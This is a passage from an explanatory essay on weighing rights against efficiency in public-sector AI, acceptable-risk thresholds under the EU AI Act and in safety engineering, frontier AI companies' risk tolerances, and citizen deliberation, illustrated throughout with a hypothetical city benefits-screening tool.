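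Some will find that number offensive, but it at least opens the city's position to challenge. Beckers and colleagues point out that the penalty can be so large that a policy without disproportionate harm is always preferred. If every available policy harms some listed group, the comparison falls back on the sum of individual harms. Someone must also decide which groups to list, and these could include people whose homes lie in the path of a new motorway as well as the usual categories of race and gender.

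A group penalty still depends only on harm, so it would leave out the woman whom the tool flagged because of her nationality but who got her money on time.

### No common unit, or no possible comparison

No number of weeks of delay seems to be exactly as bad as one act of discrimination. Philosophers call values incommensurable when they have no common unit of this kind. The philosopher Ruth Chang distinguishes this from incomparability, the much stronger claim that the two cannot be compared at all, which people often infer from incommensurability.

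The lack of a common unit for harms does not by itself excuse a city from comparing its options, because we can rank extreme cases without one. A tool that flags thousands of people because of their nationality is worse than one that pays a single claimant a day late. We can be sure of this without knowing how many late payments would be as bad as one case of discrimination.

Suppose one tool delays 400 people and ignores nationality, another delays 100 but sometimes uses nationality, and officials cannot say that either is worse. If the tools are equally bad, even a tiny improvement should break the tie, so the first tool should become the better one if it delayed 399 people. If the officials still can't decide, the two were not equal. This is the small-improvement argument, which the philosopher Joseph Raz used as a test of incommensurability. Opponents reply that the officials may not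 know which tool is worse, or that "worse" is too vague to settle close cases.

A framework that gives every option one score cannot record the judgement that neither of two tools is clearly worse. If one tool scores 14 and the other 15, the city gets a ranking, even if the people who produced the scores would have made that judgement. A scorecard that lists delay and discrimination separately avoids this false ranking and still shows when one tool is better on every line.

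### Can a company manage risks to rights?

The dispute has practical consequences under Article 9 of the EU's AI Act, which requires companies that provide high-risk systems to continuously manage known and foreseeable risks to "health, safety or fundamental rights". Fundamental rights are those in the EU's Charter, such as human dignity and the protection of personal data. Karen Yeung, a legal scholar at the University of Birmingham, argued in 2025 that companies cannot simply manage risks to these rights alongside risks to health and safety.

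One reason concerns what counts as harm. *Real World Cases of Annex III AI Act applications* (MacLaren, Ceross, Yeung and colleagues, 2024) defines harm as an interference with a fundamental right. By that definition, if the tool flags a woman because of her nationality, it has already harmed her by interfering with her right not to face discrimination, even if a clerk clears the flag that afternoon, whereas a brake that nearly fails has injured nobody. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) contrasts this quantitative formula with the abstract legal concepts involved in fundamental rights, and treats health and safety as easier to measure.

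Interfering with a right also requires a particular kind of justification. The *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that the Charter allows limits on rights only if they are proportionate and respect the essence of the right. If a supplier cuts the number of people its tool flags because of their nationality from 50 a year to 5, an engineer could reasonably report a 90 per cent reduction in risk. But a court hearing one of the five remaining cases would ask whether the city had a good enough reason to treat that claimant differently, and the fact that 45 other people were spared would not be such a reason.

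Who makes these judgements also matters. Smuha and Yeung, in *The European Union's AI Act*, trace how the European Commission came to regulate AI much as it regulates toys and medical devices. Its 2021 proposal relied heavily on providers assessing their own systems and gave no rights to the people subjected to those systems. The final Act added rights to complain to the authorities and to receive an explanation of some decisions, but it kept the product-safety approach.

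Under that approach, a company can show that it complies by following technical standards and putting a CE mark on its product. Gornet and Maxwell (2024) write in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that nobody had ever used the mark to attest compliance with fundamental rights. Yeung and Shaw, whose research appears in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, think standard-setting works for minimum levels of health and safety but has serious shortcomings for rights. Well-resourced companies can shape the standards to suit their commercial interests. Yeung and Shaw want the European Commission to take charge by issuing "common specifications" for politically contested digital products.

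The point about justification is the strongest of these, because it would hold even if measurement were perfect and the standards committees were honest. But safety and rights are less distinct than the argument implies. The Charter also protects life and bodily integrity, so a machine that crushes a worker's hand affects a fundamental right. Safety regulators routinely manage that risk, and few people object. Either some rights are suitable for risk management, or safety regulation already involves more moral judgement than engineers admit, or both.

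Lawyers disagree about what the Act should have done instead. Almada and Petit, in *The EU AI Act*, call it a "medley" of product safety and rights protection that may deliver too little of either. Cocito, Marquenie and De Hert (2024), in *Risk, Harm and Damage as Preset Rational Categories in AI Literature*, see an earlier problem. Drawing on the philosopher John Dewey, they argue that people usually feel that something is wrong before they can name it, much as a patient feels ill before a doctor makes a diagnosis. A form that immediately asks for risks, harms or damage may miss unease that does not yet fit a category. They believe that tying harm closely to human rights also narrows the discussion.

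### Rights assessments under Article 27

Article 27 of the Act requires certain organisations to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it. The duty mainly covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. If the benefits office were in the EU, it would have to describe how it will use the tool, whom the tool is likely to affect and what harm those people face. It would also have to explain how staff will oversee the tool and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how they will handle complaints.

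This assessment suits the critics of measurement better than a five-point scale, because the city doesn't have to turn the answers into a total. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) treats the assessment as a useful model for other decisions. It recommends reconsidering a system when the organisation cannot adequately control the risks, and updating the assessment after any material change.

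But an assessment may have little effect on the decision. In *The European Union's AI Settlement* (2025; also published by the Oxford Law Blogs, 2025), Gauci points out that the Act contains no general review in which an individual's right can defeat a system that passes its technical audit. Gauci advises companies to treat the rights assessment as a record within their risk system, not as "a separate moral tribunal". *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) lists how much weight regulators will give these assessments as an open question.

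Gill-Pedro (2025), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, interprets Article 27 as a minimum standard for these assessments, so national authorities could require stricter scrutiny before a public body uses a system. They cannot tighten most of the duties on providers, because the Act harmonises those fully across the EU.

Organisations that carry out these assessments will want to know how serious an interference with a right is. To help them grade it, Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2022) proposed a questionnaire to the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*. The questionnaire turns a system's possible effects on rights into graded risk factors, which helps an organisation spot the cases that need close attention, although the grades depend on judgement, as they do on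 any severity scale.

A better-known attempt comes from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy, who wanted to show that judges balance rights rationally. In the simplest version of his "weight formula", a judge rates the interference with a right as light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4), rates the importance of the competing aim on the same scale, and divides the first number by the second. If flagging people by nationality is a serious interference and the money saved is of moderate importance, the result is 4 ÷ 2 = 2, and the right prevails. If the judge calls the interference moderate, the result is 1, and the right and the aim have equal weight. The whole dispute is therefore about whether the interference is serious, but a judge who uses the formula must take a position on that and defend it.

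Practitioners need help before they start using formulas. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency interviewed people who develop, sell and use AI in areas such as asylum, education and employment. In *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the agency describes practical guidance on the AI Act as much needed and warns that the Act's broad definitions could open loopholes.

### Forbidden boundaries

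A city could also refuse to weigh certain wrongs. In the conceptual paper *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, Ahn (2026) proposes a two-stage rule. An organisation first excludes every use of AI that fails minimum rights constraints, whatever its other strengths. It then compares the remaining options on several criteria, such as performance and the quality of oversight, and a strength on one can make up for a weakness on another. The rights constraints need a justification of their own.

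Suppose the city is choosing between three tools for the benefits office that cause 1,600, 1,800 and 800 person-weeks of delay, and the third uses nationality to choose whom to flag. A manager who minimised total delay would choose the third. Under Ahn's rule, the city would reject it outright and compare the other two. It would probably settle on the one with 1,600 person-weeks, accepting twice as much delay to avoid the discrimination.

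Ahn worries that an organisation that maximises overall benefit can justify sacrificing a minority, for example by tolerating more errors for a small group to improve accuracy overall. Some courts already limit such sacrifices. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked passenger plane. It held that the state may not sacrifice innocent passengers, even to save people on the ground.

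The principle in Ahn's title is narrower and forbids an AI agent to take consequential actions in the outside world beyond limits that people have authorised in advance. A separate monitor would block any such action, move the system to a safe state and keep a record, and a human would have to approve any restart. Ahn takes the image from the forbidden tree in Genesis, only as an analogy. The paper reports no working version or data.

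Boundaries of this kind are hard to apply when harm is a matter of probability. Every tool and every clerk has some chance of treating a claimant differently because of her nationality. If the city forbids any chance of discrimination, it can't process claims at all. If it forbids only a chance above 1 per cent, it has to measure the chance and defend the 1 per cent figure, so it is setting a threshold again. A boundary works best for things a designer does on purpose, such as giving the software a nationality field to use in its decisions, and less well for a tool that learns to infer nationality from postcodes.

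Boundaries can also conflict. The city has to record claimants' nationality to find out whether the tool discriminates by it, but a strict rule against using such data would prevent the test.

### The case for weighing anyway

Judges have balanced rights against other aims for decades, which is evidence against the claim that it can't be done. Under the proportionality test, a court asks whether a measure has a legitimate aim, whether it helps achieve that aim, whether a less intrusive measure would do, and whether the benefit justifies the interference. In 2020 a court in The Hague applied similar reasoning to SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting welfare fraud. It accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim but ruled that the law behind the system did not fairly balance that aim against people's privacy, partly because the system was too opaque.

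Critics of measurement can use that example, because the Dutch judges compared the two sides without a common unit and without multiplying the intrusion by the number of households. They also gave reasons that the government could answer on appeal. Proportionality is therefore evidence that rights can be compared with other aims, but it doesn't support adding them into one total. A city official with a spreadsheet also lacks the independence and the hearing for both sides that helped make the court's balancing acceptable.

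A stronger objection is that refusing to compare harms does not avoid a trade-off. If the benefits office can afford one more clerk, she can either speed up the checks on flagged claims or examine old decisions for discrimination. Wherever the city assigns her, it has treated one task as more important this year. If it declines to explain the choice because the values are incommensurable, claimants have no reasoning to challenge. One reply is that the city owes them a reason but can give one without measuring delay and discrimination on a common scale. That seems right for one clerk, but it is harder to sustain for a national government that makes thousands of such choices and wants them to be consistent.

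In *Truly Risk Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Martin Ebers makes the related complaint that the AI Act lacks a proper analysis of risks against benefits. The city's tool catches 100 serious errors a year. Under a law based only on a system's dangers, an office might drop the tool and go back to manual checks that delayed 600 people.

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar who ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, is the best-known defender of cost-benefit analysis. Sunstein argues that people judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example of it. After a newspaper story about one spectacular benefit fraud, councillors may demand more flags, although four out of five flags are already wrong. A table of costs and benefits also shows them the 400 delayed claimants. Sunstein also thinks the analysis protects against organised interests, because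 a lobbyist who wants a rule has to show what it would achieve and what it would cost everyone else.

The economist Frank Ackerman and the lawyer Lisa Heinzerling, two leading critics of the method, answer that it has biases of its own. Analysts leave out benefits that they can't price, or mention them without adding them to the total, so in practice dignity often counts as zero. Lobbyists can also influence the numbers, since regulated companies supply many of the cost estimates and have a reason to exaggerate them. Pricing a harm by what people would pay to avoid it creates another problem for the benefits office. A claimant with £20 in the bank can't offer much to avoid a four-week delay, so this approach would put the lowest price on the delay for the people it hurts most.

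Sunstein accepts that analysts can't quantify everything, and recommends break-even analysis when they can't. Extra checks that cost the city £60,000 a year and prevent 200 four-week delays are worth having if preventing each delay is worth at least £300. The councillors can decide whether sparing someone a month of worry is worth that much without calculating its exact value, and a claimant who has been through such a delay can tell them what it was like.

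## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

Some people with sound claims will still get their money late, however many clerks the city hires. Someone has to decide whether this residual risk is low enough for the city to use the tool. Engineers have written detailed standards for assessing and reducing risks, but even these standards leave that decision to judgement.

### Tolerable risk in safety standards

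ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines tolerable risk as the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. Electropedia's *tolerable risk* (2013), an entry in an online engineering vocabulary, uses almost the same definition, taken from the guide's 1999 edition. It adds that organisations reach tolerable risk by repeatedly assessing the risk and reducing it. They can stop once the risk is tolerable, so the meaning of "tolerable" determines how much work they must do.

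The definition allows for limits that change over time. For example, most people once accepted driving without seat belts. But the definition doesn't explain how to identify society's values, or what to do when people disagree. Taxpayers may accept 400 late payments a year more readily than claimants do. Billarand (2022), in a presentation on radiation protection, cites the US Environmental Protection Agency, whose target for each person's risk from a carcinogen depends on how many people are exposed to it.

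Risk managers have several methods for setting a limit, and Ziosi and colleagues describe three that would give the city different answers:

- Risk-bearing capacity is the amount of risk an organisation can take on without endangering its own stability. The city can easily bear 400 delays, because other people do the waiting.
- European transport regulators require a new system to add no more risk than the existing state of the art. If the city compares the tool with its old manual process, which delayed 600 sound claims, the tool passes.
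- ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable", requires an organisation to keep reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost far too much. The tool fails if the city could cheaply cap each hold at one week.

Choosing a method therefore means choosing whose losses count and what to compare them with. *Risk criteria*, a guide from the risk consultancy DNV, describes an organisation's numerical limits as its own judgement, "guided but not determined by technical advice". NIST likewise leaves risk tolerance to organisations, regulators and others. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) repeats NIST's advice to stop development when a system presents unacceptable risk, and tells developers to set their own thresholds for that.

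### One in a billion

Some industries set numerical limits on risk. Ziosi and colleagues report that in American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable", and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between those levels, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

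European certification guidance explains how regulators arrived at the aviation figure. Airliners had historically had about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and faults in the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they set a limit of one in ten million flight-hours for all such faults together. They then assumed, "arbitrarily" according to the guidance, that an aircraft has about 100 potential faults that could cause a catastrophe, and divided the limit equally among them, which gave one in a billion for each. The figure therefore rests on accident records, an arbitrary assumption about the number of faults, and a value judgement that the existing level of safety was good enough.

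The nuclear limits have a more public history. In 1987, after a long inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B power station, the inquiry's inspector, Frank Layfield, recommended that the safety regulator publish guidance on tolerable risk. The regulator issued a draft for comment the next year and a revised version in 1992. The guidance distinguished "tolerable" from "acceptable", though Billarand notes that ISO treats them as synonyms. People tolerate a risk when they put up with it for a benefit and expect someone to keep reviewing it and reduce it further if possible.

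Several conditions made these numbers workable. Almost everyone agrees that a plane crash is a catastrophe, and a flight-hour is a clear unit of exposure. A single aircraft would have to fly for about 114,000 years to log a billion hours, so nobody can test the limit directly. Engineers instead test individual parts and calculate how their failures could combine. They can do this because a certified design changes little and its parts fail at fairly steady rates. The industry can also check the calculations against decades of accident investigations. As Ziosi and colleagues point out, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, so a manufacturer can't relax the limit to meet a launch date.

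The benefits office meets some of these conditions. It can count its late payments far more easily than an engineer can estimate the chance of a crash, so it could adopt a limit such as "no more than 1 per cent of sound claims held for over a week". But it lacks agreement on how bad a delay is and an outside authority to set the limit, and better data would not provide either.

### "Judged to be acceptable" in the AI Act

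The AI Act sets no numerical limit on residual risk. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires that the risk remaining from each hazard, and from a high-risk system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable". Article 9(5) doesn't specify who judges this, but in practice it will usually be the provider, the company responsible for the system's design. The provider must also eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is "technically feasible", and test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds fixed beforehand, though the Act doesn't set the values of those thresholds.

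The requirement applies to stand-alone systems on the Act's list from 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. The original date was August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lists delays in preparing technical standards among its reasons.

The most detailed analysis of the clause, Fraser and Bello y Villarino's *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023), covers its drafts. They criticised the Commission's first version for requiring companies to reduce risks "as far as possible" without letting them consider cost. They argued that companies would not know where to stop, because they can always add one more precaution.

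They found evidence in medical device regulation, where the Commission had insisted on a similar rule. The organisations that certify devices said they were unsure when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised clients to keep their economic analysis in a separate document. In practice, certifiers came to accept "state of the art" precautions, which means roughly good industry practice, as proof that a company had done everything possible. The industry therefore ended up setting its own limit under a rule that had looked stricter than any cost-benefit test.

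Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred a test of reasonableness, drawn partly from the law of negligence. The test depends on how likely and how severe the harm is, how burdensome a precaution would be, and how much the precaution would reduce the usefulness of the activity. A speed limit of five kilometres per hour would prevent many deaths, but it would defeat the purpose of driving. They suggested ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") as a compromise, because under it a company must usually take a precaution unless the burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

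Suppose the supplier of the city's tool could add three checks:

| | Yearly cost | Delays prevented | Cost per delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check A | £20,000 | 200 | £100 |
| Check B | £20,000 | 20 | £1,000 |
| Check C | £1,000,000 | 2 | £500,000 |

"As far as possible" requires all three. ALARP requires the supplier to do the first but not the third. Whether it requires the second is arguable and depends on how bad a four-week delay is for someone living on benefits.

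Fraser and Bello y Villarino acknowledged the objection that companies making these value judgements would have a financial interest in the result. They therefore wanted regulators with political legitimacy to guide the decisions, and people affected by the systems to contribute. The European Parliament had proposed that risks be "reasonably judged" acceptable, with experts and outside stakeholders involved where relevant. The final clause omits both the "reasonably judged" wording and the reference to experts and stakeholders, but adopts Parliament's "technically feasible".

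A company could read "technically feasible" as strictly as "as far as possible", but Article 9 also limits risk management to risks that a provider can "reasonably" reduce through design or information, which supports a more flexible reading. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting the Act through proportionality and the principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The law therefore still requires a value judgement and leaves most of the uncertainty about how to make it, but it no longer includes the wording that would have involved outsiders.

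### How much evidence is enough

A defender of measurement might propose that analysts estimate the probabilities and officials decide how much risk to accept. Philosophers of science have disagreed since the 1950s about whether analysts can keep value judgements out of their estimates.

In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgements as part of their work. No amount of evidence makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want much more confidence that a drug contains no lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the possibility of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk".

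The city's software faces the same problem each time it decides whether to flag a claim. Let *p* be the probability that a claim contains a serious error, C1 the cost of a wrong flag and C2 the cost of a missed error. Flagging the claim has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C1, and letting it through has an expected cost of *p* × C2. Flagging is therefore the cheaper choice when:

*p* > C1 ÷ (C1 + C2)

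If missing an error is four times as harmful as wrongly flagging a claim, the city should flag claims with a probability of error above 0.2. If wrongly flagging a claim is four times as harmful, the cut-off rises to 0.8.

Suppose the software's probabilities are accurate. It gives 20 claims a 90 per cent chance of a serious error, 80 claims a 40 per cent chance and 400 claims a 12.5 per cent chance. The remaining 9,500 claims have about a 2 per cent chance each. The cut-off then has a large effect:

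| Cost of wrong flag : missed error | Cut-off | Claims flagged | Errors caught | Sound claims delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 9 | 0.1 | 500 | 100 | 400 |
| 1 : 4 | 0.2 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 : 1 | 0.8 | 20 | 18 | 2 |

The top row matches the tool the city already uses. Flagging the 400 claims that each have a 12.5 per cent chance of error makes sense only if missing an error is more than seven times as bad as delaying a sound claim. The city acts as if it had agreed to that ratio, though it may never have discussed it.

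Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses and can instead report how probable each one is, leaving others to decide what to do. He added that a scientist usually can't foresee every use of a result, and that different uses call for different degrees of confidence, so no single standard for acceptance could suit them all.

This is good advice for the benefits office. If the supplier's software shows only "flag" or "no flag", the supplier has already chosen a cut-off. If the software shows a probability, the council can choose the cut-off in public, using a table like the one above, and a claimant can argue that the ratio should be 1:4 instead of 1:9.

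But the philosopher Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that values also enter before anyone has a probability to report. In one of her examples, pathologists examined the same liver slides from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and disagreed about which showed cancer. A scientist who counts doubtful slides as cancer is more likely to overstate the danger, and one who leaves them out is more likely to understate it. Either choice carries inductive risk and affects the final estimate.

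To build the city's tool, someone had to label which old claims contained a serious error. Suppose a fifth of the "errors" were borderline, such as a claimant who reported a week's overtime late. Each claim in the large group of 400 has a 12.5 per cent chance of error if those cases are counted, and 10 per cent if they aren't. If the council had set the cut-off at 11 per cent, the labelling decision alone would determine whether staff hold those 400 claims, and the councillors might never hear about it.

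Douglas argues that values can help determine how much evidence is enough, but can't replace evidence. Gregor Betz has since defended a version of Jeffrey's position, arguing that scientists can avoid controversial value judgements by making their uncertainty explicit. For example, the supplier could report "between 10 and 12.5 per cent, depending on how we treat late reports". This works well for one disputed choice, but a large model involves hundreds, and someone must decide which of them matter enough to tell the council about.

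Deciding how much to test raises a similar problem. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) consider how much testing the EU may require from companies with the most advanced general-purpose models. They suggest starting with cheap tests, because a model that fails an easy version of a hacking task probably can't do the real task. If a model passes, the regulator can require more realistic and expensive tests. They want better methods for comparing what each test reveals with the burden it imposes, but they still expect the final balance to require a "normative judgment" about what ought to be done.

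### Accepting a risk and having it imposed

The philosopher Behnam Taebi distinguishes social acceptance of a risk from its ethical acceptability, which concerns whether imposing the risk is justified. People may put up with a technology because they know little about it or have no realistic alternative. Even if the city publishes its cut-off and almost nobody objects, the risk may still be unjustified. Claimants can't take their claims to another city, so their continued applications don't show whether the delays are fair.

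People may also reject a risk that is small, fairly shared and well worth taking. ISO/IEC's definition of tolerable risk makes such cases hard to describe, because it refers both to what people accept and to the values they base that acceptance on.

Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, gives more weight to who bears a risk and who gains from it. He argues that each of us has a presumptive right not to be put in danger by others. They may override that right only if the danger is part of a fair social practice of risk-taking that works to our advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but each gains from being able to drive. A total benefit greater than the total harm isn't enough, because a benefit to one person doesn't automatically justify a risk to another.

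At the benefits office, claimants bear the delays while the city saves money. The city could try to meet Hansson's condition by spending the savings on faster service, so that every claim normally takes two days less. About 4 per cent of people with sound claims face a 28-day delay, which averages 1.2 days across everyone with a sound claim. If every day counts equally, the typical claimant is better off.

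But the tool flags 8 per cent of sound claims from foreign nationals and 3 per cent of those from citizens, so the expected delay is 2.2 days for foreign nationals and 0.8 for citizens. Foreign nationals lose more than the two days they gain, while citizens keep most of the benefit. An average for all claimants would hide this difference. Even if foreign nationals gained time on average, that would not settle whether flagging them more often violates a right.

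Hansson's condition depends heavily on how broadly the city defines the practice. If the city counts only the tool, the 400 delayed claimants have clearly lost. If it counts all public services over a lifetime, it could argue that nearly everyone benefits, and could use that argument to justify almost any risk. The condition is still useful because it requires the city to say what each group gets in return.

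van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, published in October, turn similar ideas into tests for robots that keep learning after their release. They argue that nobody can make such robots match human values perfectly, partly because people disagree about values and change them. Designers should therefore ask when the remaining risk is acceptable, and their answer has three conditions:

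- **Limited.** There must be credible limits to the harm. Besides likelihood and severity, designers should consider how many people face the risk, how vulnerable they are, how long the effects last, whether anyone can reverse them, and whether small risks could accumulate.
- **Justified.** The decision to tolerate the risk must have a public justification that covers who bears it, who has the power to accept it, and who can get protection or redress.
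- **Modifiable.** People must be able to revise the assessment. A playground that was once safe may need new equipment if hotter summers make the slides burn children.

The condition of limited harm differs from the usual practice of multiplying likelihood by severity. Van Lier and colleagues hold that a low probability doesn't make a catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable, but that a fairly frequent failure may be tolerable if its effects are contained and easy to repair. For example, the city might accept a hundred two-day delays but not a small chance that a claimant loses her home.

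Van Lier and colleagues also recommend introducing robots step by step, as a social experiment that people can change or stop. For the benefits office, that could mean using the tool in one district for six months, with a one-week limit on holds, emergency payments for people in difficulty, and a vote before the city expands it. The proposal is conceptual, and they do not report a trial. They also leave open who decides whether a public justification is good enough, so a city could believe it had met all three conditions while claimants disagreed.

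### Thresholds for the most capable AI systems

Developers of the most capable AI models have no equivalent of aviation's accident records. Most therefore rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger precautions. A company might decide that a model needs stronger security if it can substantially help someone make a biological weapon.

A model's capabilities are only a proxy for its risk. Ziosi and colleagues explain that a capability threshold shows that a harm is possible but often leaves out its likelihood or severity, which also depend on factors such as who wants to misuse the model. An unchanged model may become more dangerous if more criminals learn to use it. Capability thresholds also suit some harms poorly, because testing what a model can do won't reveal whether an employer uses it to violate applicants' rights.

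Companies also use their thresholds differently. Some stop development or withhold a release when a model reaches a threshold, while others apply progressively stricter safeguards. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a safety margin, to allow for tests that underestimate a model or safeguards that fail. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave this margin out.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which researchers at SaferAI published in December 2025, compares the safety policies of 12 companies. The researchers scored each policy from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 criteria, weighted by importance and grouped into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it.

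Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. Cohere scored lowest with 8, and the median was 18. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

Companies scored especially low on setting a risk tolerance, with Meta doing best at 22 per cent. Some described the outcomes they want to avoid. xAI's policy referred to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, and OpenAI's defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But no company stated what probability of such an outcome it would accept, whereas aviation regulators set that number.

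No company explained how it chose its risk tolerance. All except Google DeepMind scored zero for seeking outside guidance or public input on it. Google DeepMind scored 10 per cent for referring to research and to information from industry forums, neither of which is public input.

The overall scores also depend on value judgements. SaferAI took its criteria from the framework by Campos and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the assessment, so a low score partly means that a company did not follow SaferAI's own approach. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had also helped write the policy of G42, which came third. SaferAI scored Meta slightly higher than Google DeepMind, whereas another group, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent.

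The researchers assessed what companies promise in writing, not how well their procedures work or whether they keep their promises. The finding about public input is more robust than the ranking, because changing the weights would not change whether a policy contains a commitment. A company may have consulted people without mentioning it, but outsiders could not then hold it to continuing.

Many developers also judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to some baseline. If a competitor has already released an equally dangerous model, a company may decide that its own would add little. The Anthropic and OpenAI policies that SaferAI assessed both contained such clauses, though Anthropic released a new version in February 2026. The comparison is reasonable for a single decision, since withholding a model may achieve little if everyone can already get another. But when each company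 uses the others as its baseline, the total risk can keep rising while each step looks small, and an absolute limit would reveal that increase.

A company must also decide whether a threshold applies only once it has observed a dangerous ability or as soon as it expects one. Suppose a developer promises stricter safeguards once AI greatly speeds up its own research. The developer could wait until it has measured a large speed-up, or act when it expects the next model to cause one.

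Rudner's argument helps explain why a company might act on the expectation. Waiting for firm evidence reduces the chance of a false alarm but increases the chance of acting too late, and a company that is more worried about acting too late should act on weaker evidence. But outsiders find an expectation harder to check than a test result. The same company would make the forecast, set the threshold and decide whether the threshold had been met. A less cautious developer could therefore use equally private expectations to conclude that it had not been met.

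### Should the public set the limit?

Ziosi and colleagues cite proposals for public input into these thresholds, including panels of different groups with a stake in the outcome. The argument for public input is that if a company accepts a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance that its model contributes to thousands of deaths, most of the people it endangers are neither its customers nor its shareholders and have no vote on its board.

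One objection is that most people find small probabilities hard to judge. Few have a settled view on whether a risk of one in a million is ten times better than one in 100,000. A panel could avoid some of this difficulty by comparing outcomes and precautions instead of choosing a probability. Its members might decide whether they would accept a six-month delay to a useful medical model in return for halving a given risk, and analysts could work out a threshold from their answers.

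Secrecy is a harder problem, because a developer can't safely tell a large panel exactly how its model might help someone build a weapon. A smaller group could see more after security checks, but it would be less representative. The panel could set the tolerable level of harm without seeing the technical details, and inspectors with full access could then check whether the developer stays below it.

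It is also unclear which public should decide. A model released in California may endanger people in Kenya, and a panel drawn from one country would have no obvious authority to accept a risk on behalf of people in the other. Companies could consult panels in several countries, but they would then need a rule for resolving disagreements between them. Adopting the strictest limit would give the most cautious panel a veto, while averaging the limits would expose some people to more risk than their own panel had accepted.

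Defenders of expert standards can add that aviation became very safe without passengers choosing between a risk of one in a billion and one in a hundred million. That is a good argument against requiring a public vote on every risk limit. It doesn't support letting AI companies set the limits, because aviation's limit comes from a public agency that answers to an elected government and can ground an aircraft.

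## Deliberation with the people affected

Under ISO 31000, organisations are supposed to communicate and consult with interested parties throughout the risk cycle, from setting the criteria to monitoring the results. Ziosi and colleagues left this activity out of their survey of open problems to keep its scope manageable. Critics of measurement think it matters more than any other activity, and they want deliberation, which is more demanding than consultation. Deliberation is structured discussion in which participants give reasons, hear others and may change their minds before a decision is made. How much it affects the decision depends largely on the details of the procedure.

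### How a deliberation works

Suppose the city's contract for its screening tool is up for renewal, and the council convenes a panel of 18 people to consider whether to keep the tool.

The city first has to choose the participants. It could invite advocacy groups, ask for volunteers or draw names by lot. Organisers of citizens' juries usually draw lots and then adjust the result so that the jury resembles the population in age, sex and other respects. A lottery among all residents would work badly here. If 4 per cent of the city's adults claim benefits, a randomly chosen panel of 18 has a 48 per cent chance of including no claimants. The city could avoid this by reserving half the seats for people whose claims it has held.

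The panel then needs evidence of how many sound claims the tool delays and how many errors it catches. Its members would question the supplier, a clerk, a welfare adviser and someone who waited four weeks. They also need the right to ask for information the city left out, such as the rate of wrong flags by nationality. A facilitator keeps the confident members from doing all the talking. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, a platform for research on Amsterdam, people in the European Commission's citizen panels work in groups of about 12 and also meet as a whole panel.

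At the end, the panel writes down its recommendations, the reasons for them and any dissent. Someone at the city should then respond. The rules might require a written reply to every recommendation within two months, or they might not require a reply at all. They should also specify who can stop the project. Most panels can only advise, so elected politicians or managers usually keep that power.

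Amsterdam has put many of these details into law. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), a municipal ordinance, sets up an advisory council of six to twelve members, made up of benefit recipients and representatives of their organisations. The city appoints the members, aims to divide the seats equally between the two groups, and allows each organisation at most one seat. An independent chair runs the meetings. The city must provide information in good time, explain policy questions and help the council write its advice. The council has six weeks to answer a request and can extend this once by up to four weeks. The city must expressly weigh advice that arrives on time but doesn't have to follow it, and the ordinance doesn't require a written explanation if the city rejects the advice.

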